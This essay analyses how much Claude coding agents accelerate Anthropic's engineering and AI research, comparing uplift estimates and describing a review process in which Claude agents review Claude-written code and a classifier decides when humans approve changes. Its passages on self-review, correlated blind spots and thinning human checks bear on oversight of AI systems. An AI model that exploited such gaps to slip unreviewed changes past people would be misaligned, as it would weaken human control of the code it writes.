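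Suppose a chart would save an engineer's colleagues one hour of work but take four hours to program by hand, so nobody makes it. If Claude can produce it with ten minutes of the engineer's attention, the chart becomes worth making, and the engineer merges a few hundred more lines of code. The company gains less than an hour, but someone estimating how long the engineer's week would have taken without AI will count the chart as four hours of work.

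Redwood Research distinguished these two ways of counting in its April 2026 post about the survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. "Current work acceleration" is how much longer the company's recent work would have taken without AI, so it includes all four hours. "Serial labor acceleration" is how many times faster employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to do equally well without AI. This second measure is closer to uplift, and the chart adds very little to it.

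Even this comparison is a little artificial. As a reader of the Redwood Research post pointed out, people working several times faster without AI still wouldn't write as much code as people with AI do, because writing it by hand would still take a lot of time. They would spend the time on other things.

### Amdahl's law

Coding is only part of an engineer's job, and this limits how much faster coding can help. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same point about processors in 1967. Suppose coding takes a fraction *f* of the time a piece of work needs, and AI makes coding *s* times faster. If the work originally took one unit of time, the coding now takes *f* ÷ *s* and everything else still takes 1 − *f*. The whole job therefore goes faster by

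1 ÷ [(1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*].

An engineer who works 40 hours a week and spends 40% of them coding has 16 hours of coding and 24 hours of other work. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the 16 hours shrink to two, and the week's work takes 26 hours. The engineer gets through the same mix of work 40 ÷ 26, or about 1.54, times as fast. If coding took no time, the week's work would still take 24 hours, only two fewer, and the multiple would be 40 ÷ 24, or about 1.67.

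The limit is tighter when coding is a smaller part of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example in which generating a design takes 20% of the time. Making that step 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and even if the step took no time, the factor would be only 1.25. The paper also warns that real work isn't strictly sequential. An engineer can hold a meeting while an agent writes code, which saves more time than this calculation implies. But a faster agent may save no time if its code has to wait for a review scheduled for Thursday.

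Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to itself in *When AI builds itself*. The company says that human code review is a new bottleneck and that its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. Under that assumption, an engineer who works 1.54 times faster would hold 1.54 times as many design discussions and merge 1.54 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code, so their mix of work must have changed, and they now merge much more code for each hour they spend on other work. The value of that change depends on how well extra code can substitute for extra design, discussion and checking.

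### Kwa's calculation

Kwa tried to work this out in a July 2026 note. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing except coding, and that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. It combines the two kinds of work in a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

useful work = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

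The exponents are the shares of time that each kind of work took before AI. With this formula, doubling the code while everything else stays the same raises useful work by about 41%. Eight times as much code is three doublings, so useful work rises by a factor of 1.41 × 1.41 × 1.41, or about 2.83.

Cobb-Douglas makes one particular assumption about how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because a second left shoe is useless without another right one. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, since more of one makes up for less of the other. Cobb-Douglas sets σ at 1. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa used a more general formula in which σ can vary. If *g* is how many times more code a person produces in an hour of coding, and β is the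 share of time that coding used to take, then

uplift = [β × *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1)).

This formula also assumes that people divide their time in the most useful way. When coding becomes faster, they may do more of it because each hour now achieves more, or less of it because they soon have all the code they need. Kwa found the values of *g* that would lead to exactly eight times as much code:

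| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed per hour | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people will have moved most of their time away from coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would have freed many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, people will have moved their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup would explain the eightfold rise.

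This stability is partly luck. Kwa showed that σ has almost no effect when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to eight. The choice of σ would matter more if the rise were much smaller or larger.

### When other work is a strict bottleneck

Kwa's general formula becomes Amdahl's law when the elasticity is zero, meaning that coding and other work can't replace each other. Every feature then needs a fixed amount of each. If coding became instant, an engineer who used to spend 20 hours a week on each could spend all 40 hours on the other work, and so produce at most twice as many features and twice as much code. The amount of code could rise eightfold only if coding had originally taken at least 87.5% of the engineer's time.

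If half of the job at Anthropic was work that nobody can reduce or replace, at least three quarters of the code its engineers now merge needs another explanation. Claude may use more lines for the same feature, or engineers may be merging code that adds little. AI may also have taken over some of the other work, such as finding the cause of a fault, which would make the assumption wrong.

Kwa drew the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic and ruled out a strict bottleneck. An elasticity below 0.5 would mean that coding had become more than 23 times faster and that people spent less than 17% of their time on it. Kwa found both implausible. This inference depends on the assumption that people spend their time well. Someone confident that design and judgment are real bottlenecks can accept the eightfold figure and conclude that much of the code is wasted.

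The limit of 17% also depends on what counts as coding. If coding includes telling Claude what to write and correcting its attempts, Anthropic's engineers may still spend half their time on it. If it means only typing code, which many of them no longer do, 17% could easily be too high. Kwa noted that records of how Anthropic's staff spend their time would help to estimate the elasticity.

### Reasons the uplift could be smaller

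Some lines of code are more valuable than others, and AI probably speeds up the less important ones more. Kwa therefore divided code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts and assumed that when low-stakes code is written eight times faster, high-stakes code is written only twice as fast. This gives an uplift of between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much coding time was originally low-stakes.

Claude may also write longer code than people do. Kwa looked at the ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial who had completed some tasks with AI and some without. Their changes had about 1.83 times as many lines when they used AI, with an uncertainty range of 1.22 to 2.57. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, the eightfold increase in code would be equivalent to only about a 4.4-fold increase in code of the length people wrote before, and the uplift would be between 1.84 and 2.08.

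Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. Code per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was writing most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times and later eight times, although the newer models didn't seem much wordier. The argument is good, but Kwa acknowledged a gap in it. Engineers who merge so much code may stop reading it closely, and then nobody would ask Claude to shorten it.

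Barely useful code is harder to estimate. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the connections between a project's tasks, and code that redoes all of a project's statistics to check a single result. Kwa argued that if people spend their time sensibly, such code must be worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code, because most people produce it less than 25 times faster with AI. But people don't always spend their time sensibly, and writing code with an agent can be more fun than the work it displaces.

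Nate Rush, another METR researcher, thought an uplift of 2 was plausible but that Kwa had drawn too much from a single number. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 in the Cobb-Douglas formula.

Rush also questioned which people the eightfold figure describes. Kwa treats it as an average across everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, but an average can mislead because each extra line adds less than the one before. In the earlier example, nine engineers merge four times as much code and a tenth merges 44 times as much. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives the nine an uplift of 2 and the tenth 6.6, so the average uplift is about 2.5, lower than the 2.83 the formula gives when applied to the eightfold average.

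The assumption that coding took half of the job may be the most fragile. Kwa asked people for their estimates, chose 50% because it was roughly the median answer, and kept it fixed for simplicity. Without adjusting for longer or less useful code, the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls to 2.3 if coding took 40% of the job, and to exactly 2 if it took one third. Engineers at large companies often spend less than half their time writing code, although Anthropic's researchers may have spent more.

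If AI also made the other work 1.3 times faster, however, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Some gain of this kind is likely, because Claude can summarise documents, analyse results and search for the cause of a failure.

Kwa concluded that uplift from coding agents alone was probably above 2, with 2.5 as a central estimate. Redwood's low-confidence guess in April was 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering, based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees. The estimates are closer than they look, because code output was still rising between April and July and because modest allowances for wordy and low-value code bring Kwa's result below 2. An uplift of around 2 in the second quarter of 2026 fits both reasonably well.

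### From faster staff to faster AI progress

Even if Anthropic's staff do twice as much useful work, its models don't necessarily improve twice as fast. Researchers run experiments to find better ways of training models, and these experiments need many chips. A researcher who has ten ideas a week instead of five gains little if the company has enough computing power to test only five.

Redwood modelled this with a formula of the same type as Kwa's:

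research progress = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If staff work four times faster with the same computing power, research progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Redwood attributed about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and a third to training models with more computing power, which doesn't depend on research. Speeding up labour fourfold therefore makes overall AI progress about 1.75 times faster.

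The same steps in reverse show what it would take to double the pace. Better methods would have to arrive 2.5 times as fast, since two thirds of 2.5 plus the unchanged third makes 2. That requires labour to be about 5.3 times faster. Kwa's lower labour figure of 3.5 comes from applying Redwood's exponents to research progress alone, without the last step.

Anthropic expects a much weaker effect. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it wrote that doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Staff had reported an uplift of about fourfold, so doubling progress would take something like fortyfold. Redwood was very sceptical of this estimate. Under its formula, a fortyfold acceleration would make progress more than five times as fast, although Redwood trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.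 Redwood also mentioned a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which progress doubles when labour is accelerated about eightfold.

The dispute matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold based on how much AI speeds up progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. A company whose staff report an uplift of 4 will think it is far from the threshold if it believes it needs 40, but it is close if the right number is 5.3.

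### Why the estimates are so far apart

Much of the disagreement could come from the exponent on labour. Redwood considered anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace of progress takes an acceleration of 3.7 times at 0.7 and about 21 times at 0.3. Anthropic's figure of 40 would follow from an exponent of about 0.25, if the rest of Redwood's model is right. That is just below Redwood's range, so a modest disagreement about the importance of computing power can produce a much larger one about the required uplift.

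There is little evidence for any particular exponent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but the two versions of its model give conflicting results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies could ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective, but outsiders currently lack even subjective estimates.

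The two sides may also mean different things by uplift. Redwood's 5.3 refers to employees doing everything faster. Anthropic stressed that productivity on individual tasks doesn't turn directly into research progress or, by Amdahl's law, into overall uplift. Redwood acknowledged that Anthropic might mean that its survey result would have to reach 40. In that case, there may be little real disagreement.

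Anthropic also had a practical reason for caution. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, employees claimed several times that it had independently produced a major research advance. When the company investigated, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had followed up only on positive claims, which biases the comparison.

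Redwood's position is easier to check because it published its formula and explained its guesses. Anthropic knows more about how its researchers use computing power, but it didn't publish the model behind its estimate. Without that model, there is no good reason to accept a number as high as 40 for a true acceleration of all the work staff do.

Both estimates describe what happens if only labour speeds up, but computing power is growing too. If labour and computing power for experiments both double, Redwood's formula gives twice as much research progress, compared with 1.46 times from doubling labour alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) questioned that figure and, after allowing for the growth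 in computing power, put AI's share below 50%. Faster researchers make each extra chip more valuable, which gave Anthropic a strong incentive to buy more. Someone could therefore still count the extra chips as an indirect effect of AI, since Anthropic might not have bought them otherwise.

A faster pace also doesn't necessarily keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it would if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, raised research productivity by at least 15%. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if Claude had provided no productivity gain at the start of that period and the fourfold gain reported in the survey by the end, productivity would have risen by only about 9% per point.

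The calculation is rough, and the gain per point is probably increasing as models become more useful. AI may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares this possibility to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. In a METR (2026) note, two of the economists behind the 15% estimate wrote that the evidence for any single bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

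The table below shows the uplift under each set of assumptions and the pace of AI progress that Redwood's main formula gives for that uplift, assuming no extra computing power. Only the rows based on Kwa's method start from the eightfold rise in code.

| Assumptions | Uplift | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law: coding was 40% of the job and is now 8 times faster, with the same mix of work | 1.54 | 1.2 times |
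| Redwood Research's guess in April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.2 times |
| Kwa's method with Rush's 2.5 times as much real code | 1.6 | 1.2 times |
| Kwa's method, allowing for longer code and a smaller speedup on high-stakes code | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.3 times |
| Kwa's method, with a smaller speedup on high-stakes code only | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| Kwa's method, with every line worth as much as before | 2.8 | 1.5 times |
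| The staff survey of March 2026, taken literally | 4 | 1.75 times |

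## How large Claude-written changes are reviewed

Anthropic's engineers merge several times as much code as they did in 2024, but they can't read code that much faster, so the Claude Code team has Claude do most of the reading. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) described the process in October, eight months after Krieger's remark. Krieger's own team may work differently, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a similar account of how Labs reviews the 2,000- to 3,000-line pull requests he mentioned.

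### A 2,500-line pull request, step by step

Suppose an engineer on the Claude Code team wants to let users schedule tasks, in a 2,500-line change. The engineer first agrees on a plan with Claude. InfoQ (2026) reported in January that Cherny goes back and forth with Claude until he likes its plan, then lets it edit files without asking permission each time. He said Claude could usually finish the work in one attempt from there. Other engineers probably work similarly, but I am inferring this from one person's habits.

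Claude writes the code, runs the tests, builds the program, and runs a linter, which flags likely errors and untidy code. A second agent reads the change without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. According to Wang, Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before a person looks at them.

Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, explained in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) that Claude also adds tests. The tests catch slips well, but if Claude misunderstood the plan, it may write tests that confirm the misunderstanding.

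When the engineer opens the pull request, automated tests run on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. Several Claude agents also look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the system posts those that survive the vote, ranked by severity. According to O'Reilly's report of a conversation with Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, there are five to ten agents, each with a slightly different task. A separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

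A classifier then estimates the risk of the change and determines whether two people, one person or nobody must approve it. Changes to some areas always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's commentary on the process, lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automated tests. Wu said in July that the most critical parts of the product have code owners, who check every change by hand (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*).

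Anthropic has not published the classifier's rules. A 2,500-line change would probably need at least one person's approval, but the rules depend on risk, so a large change to an unimportant part of the product might merge without human approval. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author.

Human review is the least documented step. O'Reilly reported that for most pull requests, the reviewer skims for obvious problems and violations of design principles, and assumes the earlier checks have shown that the code works. Engineers who submit complicated changes sometimes write a document explaining them. Anthropic has not published how long a person spends reviewing a 2,500-line change, but a reviewer who skims small changes is unlikely to read every line of a large one.

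When the change reaches the front of the merge queue, the tests run again on the latest version of the codebase. The new feature starts behind a flag, a switch that turns it on for chosen users, and Anthropic's employees try it first. Customers on the newest version get it next, then those on the stable version. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn off the flag or undo the change.

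People probably approved a larger share of changes in February than in October. Wu told Willison that the team originally had a person review everything and took more than six months to hand review of some files over to Claude. When Anthropic launched its review tool for customers in 2026, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that approving a pull request was "still a human call". By October, the company's own process allowed some changes to merge without human approval.

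### Six hours of reading

Osmani, who also helped write the Claude Code team's account, argued in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up by luck. A senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it, so nobody had to plan for a shortage of reviewers. Osmani pointed out that agents now produce code much faster than anyone can read it.

Guides to code inspection commonly advise reading no more than a few hundred lines an hour. The table shows how long reading takes at different speeds. Its last column is for a pull request with about 150 added lines, the average for those Cherny merged in December 2025.

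| Reading speed | One change of 2,500 lines | Twenty changes of 150 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 12.5 hours | 15 hours |
| 400 lines an hour | 6.25 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 1,000 lines an hour | 2.5 hours | 3 hours |

Twenty changes is a realistic number for a busy day. Bai's *From Hand‑Written Code to 30 Daily PRs* put Cherny's pace at 20 to 30 pull requests a day, well above his December average. Reading 20 of them carefully at 400 lines an hour would take a full working day, leaving no time to plan the next ones. Cherny also deleted almost as many lines as he added, and a reviewer has to check that nothing else depended on the deleted lines.

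Some code takes less time to review than this. Reviewers can skim repetitive tests, and an author who agreed on a detailed plan already knows much of what the code should do. If half of the 2,500 lines were tests, and the reviewer read those at 2,000 lines an hour and the rest at 400, the review would take less than four hours. That is still far longer than most reviewers would spend on one pull request.

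The problem is worse for the company as a whole. The number of changes entering Anthropic's main shared codebase each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to Wang. Even at five minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours, or a full working day for more than 300 people. Wang reported similar pressure in Claude Code's separate codebase and described manual, line-by-line review at this speed as "incredibly difficult if not impossible".

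Other companies have the same difficulty. Kerner (2026) reported in November, in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, that 45% of 377 surveyed engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so the findings suit its business.

Work records support the general picture. Vaughan (2026) described a study by He and colleagues of 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer. The company eventually reached the target, but each reviewer's load also doubled, and automated review came to cover more changes than human review. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, drew a similar conclusion from a Harvard working paper with data on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

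### What Claude's reviews find

When Anthropic launched Code Review, it published figures from its own use of the product. Among pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 84% received at least one finding, and the average was 7.5. Among those with fewer than 50 lines, 31% received a finding, and the average was 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

A 2,500-line change should therefore receive around seven or eight findings, which is fewer per line than small changes receive. A change of more than 1,000 lines with 7.5 findings has at most 7.5 per thousand lines, while a change of under 50 lines with 0.5 findings has at least 10 per thousand. Large changes may contain more repetitive code, which has fewer faults. Claude may also miss more when it has more to read, although Anthropic assigns additional agents to large changes. The published figures aren't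 enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The 1% may also understate how many findings were wrong or trivial, because engineers who ignore such a finding may not bother to mark it as incorrect. More importantly, the figure covers only the problems Claude reported, not those Claude missed. Wu told O'Reilly that the team had measured how many bugs Claude found with different numbers of agents and had chosen a setting with a very high rate, but O'Reilly's report doesn't include the rate.

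Anthropic also reported that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. This is good evidence that many changes used to get little attention. It doesn't show that people are reading more carefully now, because Claude may have written all of the additional comments.

The best evidence about missed bugs comes from Anthropic's analysis of past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. The company found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible. It described the engineers who wrote that code as among the best in the world at building such systems. It did not say how many false alarms Claude would have raised.

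All of these bugs had escaped the checks in use at the time, so the result is strong evidence for adding Claude to human review but much weaker evidence for replacing human review. Suppose engineers write 100 serious bugs and human reviewers catch 80. Claude catches about seven of the other 20, which leaves 13. If the company then stops human review, and Claude catches 90% of the 80 bugs that people used to find, another eight escape. The total is 21, one more than with human review alone.

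Wu said the Claude Code team looked for files where Claude was catching "100% of the issues" and stopped requiring human review there. This method is sensible, but it needs a lot of data. If people had found only ten problems in a set of files, a reviewer that catches 90% of problems would still have about a one in three chance of catching all ten.

The team also adds the pull requests behind each incident to a set of test cases, then checks that changes to the AI reviewer don't make it worse at finding the bugs in them. Over time, this should make the reviewer better at catching faults like those behind past incidents, but the set won't include new kinds of fault.

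An AI reviewer can also raise too many issues. InfoQ described a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code rather than the change. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

An average AI review takes 20 minutes and costs a customer $15 to $25. Reviewing a 2,500-line change would cost more than that, but almost certainly less than paying an engineer to review it for six hours. Customers get a less strict setup than the Claude Code team does. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the product's findings don't block a merge by default, and it looks for bugs that would break a working product, not for missing tests. Anthropic advises customers to require a code owner's approval as well.

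### When Claude reviews Claude

Extra reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 30% of serious bugs. If their mistakes are independent, only about 0.2% of serious bugs will get past all five. If they all miss the same bugs, 30% will get through, the same as with one reviewer.

Claude's agents are partly independent of one another. The reviewer starts with a fresh context, so it doesn't inherit the author's reasoning, and each agent has a different task, so it looks for different things. But the agents had the same training, so they may all be wrong about the same thing, such as how a payment system behaves. The author, the bug hunters and the agents that vote on each finding could then all accept the same faulty code.

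paddo found signs of this in a test that replayed real changes from a codebase. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had its own consistent failure, omitting the same instruction in four runs out of four. Asking a different model didn't always help, since on one change every company's model failed.

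paddo also examined 51 cases in which another company's model had reviewed a change after Claude. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude accepted as real when it checked. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and another let one user read a different user's files.

This result, which paddo called "a signal, not a benchmark", suggests but doesn't prove that the models' differences were responsible. A second Claude review might have found some of the same bugs, but paddo did not run one for comparison. The first reviews used only medium effort. Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and a single large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 cases.

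When Anthropic reviewed an old faulty change again, Opus 4.7 found a bug that Opus 4.6 missed, which shows that blind spots can differ even between versions of Claude. An older or newer version might therefore be a somewhat independent reviewer, though probably less so than another company's model. Anthropic has an obvious reason not to send its source code to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers.

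Other organisations also rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. In the survey that Kerner reported, 47% of respondents worked at organisations that do this. Only 14% had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code that they applied consistently.

### Whether the code is getting worse

Anthropic reported that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. Not all staff agreed, and Anthropic gave no count of their answers. They were judging how easily another engineer could understand the code and build on it, which is partly a matter of taste. If the staff who held this view were right, Claude was still catching up with human engineers when Krieger made his remark.

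Whether the code works is easier to measure. Anthropic reported that its staff had corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often for a year, though engineers can't correct bugs they don't notice. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. However, a Claude model decided whether each session had succeeded, so it could have overlooked the same faults as the Claude that wrote the code.

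Reverts, where a team undoes a change after merging it, depend less on Claude's opinion. Between June and September 2026, the Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may not have fallen, since doubling the merged pull requests and reducing the share by 40% would mean 20% more reverts. The team also introduced better checks, and perhaps better models, during these months, so the improvement can't be credited to any one cause.

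At Honeycomb, a software company that has published its own records, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and AI wrote at least 82.6% of new code by June 2026. Incidents rose roughly in proportion to the number of changes, so a typical change was about as risky as before, but customers experienced more failures.

The same distinction applies to a figure that Hyrax (2026) took from Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, but the developers were also producing more code. If they produced 54% more, bugs per line didn't change. The median time a change spent in review rose by 441.5%, though some of that was probably time waiting for a reviewer.

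Public code provides a larger sample but a weaker measure of review, because people can merge code without checking it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that people merged 91.5% of Claude Code's pull requests on GitHub, compared with 66.4% for Cursor and 43.3% for Jules, a Google agent. Many GitHub projects have only one developer, and Amplifying warned that a high merge rate combined with a low review rate means that nobody else approved the changes.

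None of this evidence shows that Claude-written code at Anthropic causes more failures per change than human-written code did. Slow deterioration would be harder to detect. In the earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the code became more complex over time, which would not show up in a count of reverts until someone had trouble changing the code.

### The faults of spring 2026

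In April 2026, after a month of complaints that Claude Code had become less capable, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude reasoned by default before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. Users preferred better answers, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April. Anthropic had misjudged what customers wanted, but the code worked as intended.

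On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program should have cleared Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep Claude's answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

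Only the second change contained a programming error. Anthropic did not say who wrote the change, but Claude probably helped. In June, Fung wrote that she didn't think she had seen a commit made without Claude's help in the previous four months, which would include late March. Even so, doing something at every turn instead of once is a common mistake among human programmers, and there is no evidence that a person would have avoided it.

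The bug passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of automated tests, further automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Opus 4.7 later found the bug in a code review when it was given all the related codebases. Anthropic had therefore been giving its AI reviewer too little of the surrounding code, and a human reviewer looking only at the changed lines would have had the same problem.

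Claude Code's source code became public on 31 March. According to Fortune (2026), the release exposed around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Someone had published a map file, which programmers use to trace a compressed program back to its readable source. Anthropic said the release contained no sensitive customer data or credentials and blamed "a release packaging issue caused by human error".

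According to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, Cherny blamed that step for the publication of the 500,000 lines and said the team had improved the automation. InfoQ (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly made the same mistake in 2025, so an ordinary weakness in the release process is the most likely explanation. Careful review of the code would not have prevented its publication, because the fault was in how the company packaged it. It is unclear from the available accounts whether Claude had written any of the packaging settings.

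AI may still have contributed indirectly to these faults, since a team that releases more changes has less time to consider each one and more chances to make mistakes. Anthropic doesn't mention this possibility in its explanations, and it is difficult for outsiders to test.

### Reading code, checking behaviour or trusting tests

Krieger left "oversight and verification" to humans. For a person responsible for a 2,500-line change, that could mean reading the code, trying out the feature, or checking that the right tests have passed.

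Only tests can keep up with 30,000 changes a day. They run the same way every time, and a team can add one whenever something goes wrong. Wang argues that it is more useful to ask what could go wrong and which check would catch it than to ask whether a person read the code. But tests cover only what someone, or Claude, thought to test. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short passed weeks of tests because they did not include the one that would have revealed the problem.

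Checking behaviour is closer to what customers care about. A product manager who can't read code can see whether a button works, and Claude can operate a copy of Claude Code or compare a screenshot with the intended design. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, goes furthest. He no longer reads code, but has agents produce evidence that it works and questions another model about the exceptions. He excludes critical systems where a failure could threaten lives. But checking behaviour can easily miss rare faults. Someone trying out Claude Code for ten minutes would not have encountered a bug that began after an hour of inactivity, and a program with a security hole usually looks normal until an attacker finds it.

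Those hidden faults are the main reason for engineers to keep reading the code. Wu told O'Reilly in 2026 that Anthropic still expected engineers to understand every line an agent wrote, because this was the only way to prevent unknown security vulnerabilities and respond quickly to incidents. Reviewing code also teaches a team how its product works, and an AI reviewer can't learn that for them. The experiments on learning found that people understood code less well when AI had written it. In the survey Kerner reported, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

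Wu's expectation is hard to reconcile with skimming, or with 20 pull requests in a day. InfoQ reported that by October the Claude Code team was saying nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. An engineer could still understand each change without knowing the whole codebase, but only by spending the hours the new process is meant to save.

The team reads code closely where it thinks a mistake would do the most damage, and relies on Claude, tests and quick reversal for the rest. How safe this is depends on how accurately the classifier identifies risky changes. The team watches reverts and incidents for signs that it has removed too much human review, but a vulnerability that nobody has found will not show up in either. Planting known bugs in pull requests would be a better test, because the team could count how many get past the classifier, the AI reviewer and the people who approve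 the changes.

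## Task ratings and tests: how much AI research Claude does

Anthropic's own ratings show how different writing code can be from automating AI research. By those ratings, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026, the month of Krieger's remark, and 26% in August.

### From code to research

The argument that AI is automating AI research because Claude writes the code needs four premises:

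1. Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code.
2. That code includes the programs that train and test models, as well as the products.
3. Writing those programs is most of the work of AI research.
4. Claude also makes the decisions behind the programs it writes.

There is good evidence that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, at least for code merged since the spring of 2026. Krieger spoke only of products, but the figure of more than 80% covers all the code Anthropic merges, so Claude probably writes most of the research code too. The argument that Claude also does most of the research is much weaker, because research involves a lot besides programming, and people can make all the decisions about a program that Claude writes.

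*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. It places coding mainly in the design stage, alongside collecting or generating data.

Claude can write all the code for an experiment while a person makes every decision that could waste a month of computing time. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model will learn faster if it sees easy texts first. The researcher decides whether to test this before ten other ideas, what to compare it with, and how many chips to use. Claude then writes the program and starts the runs. If the new order is 1% better, the researcher has to judge whether the gain is real and whether it would hold in a much larger model.

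Researchers expected this division of labour before coding agents were common. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports that they considered engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and predicted that automation would begin with coding. Most also thought that an AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would speed up AI research significantly. Automating coding can therefore matter a great deal even if the research itself is not automated.

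Anthropic makes a similar distinction in *When AI builds itself*, writing in June 2026 that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. It also addressed the objection that choosing problems matters most. It answered that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work Claude does well.

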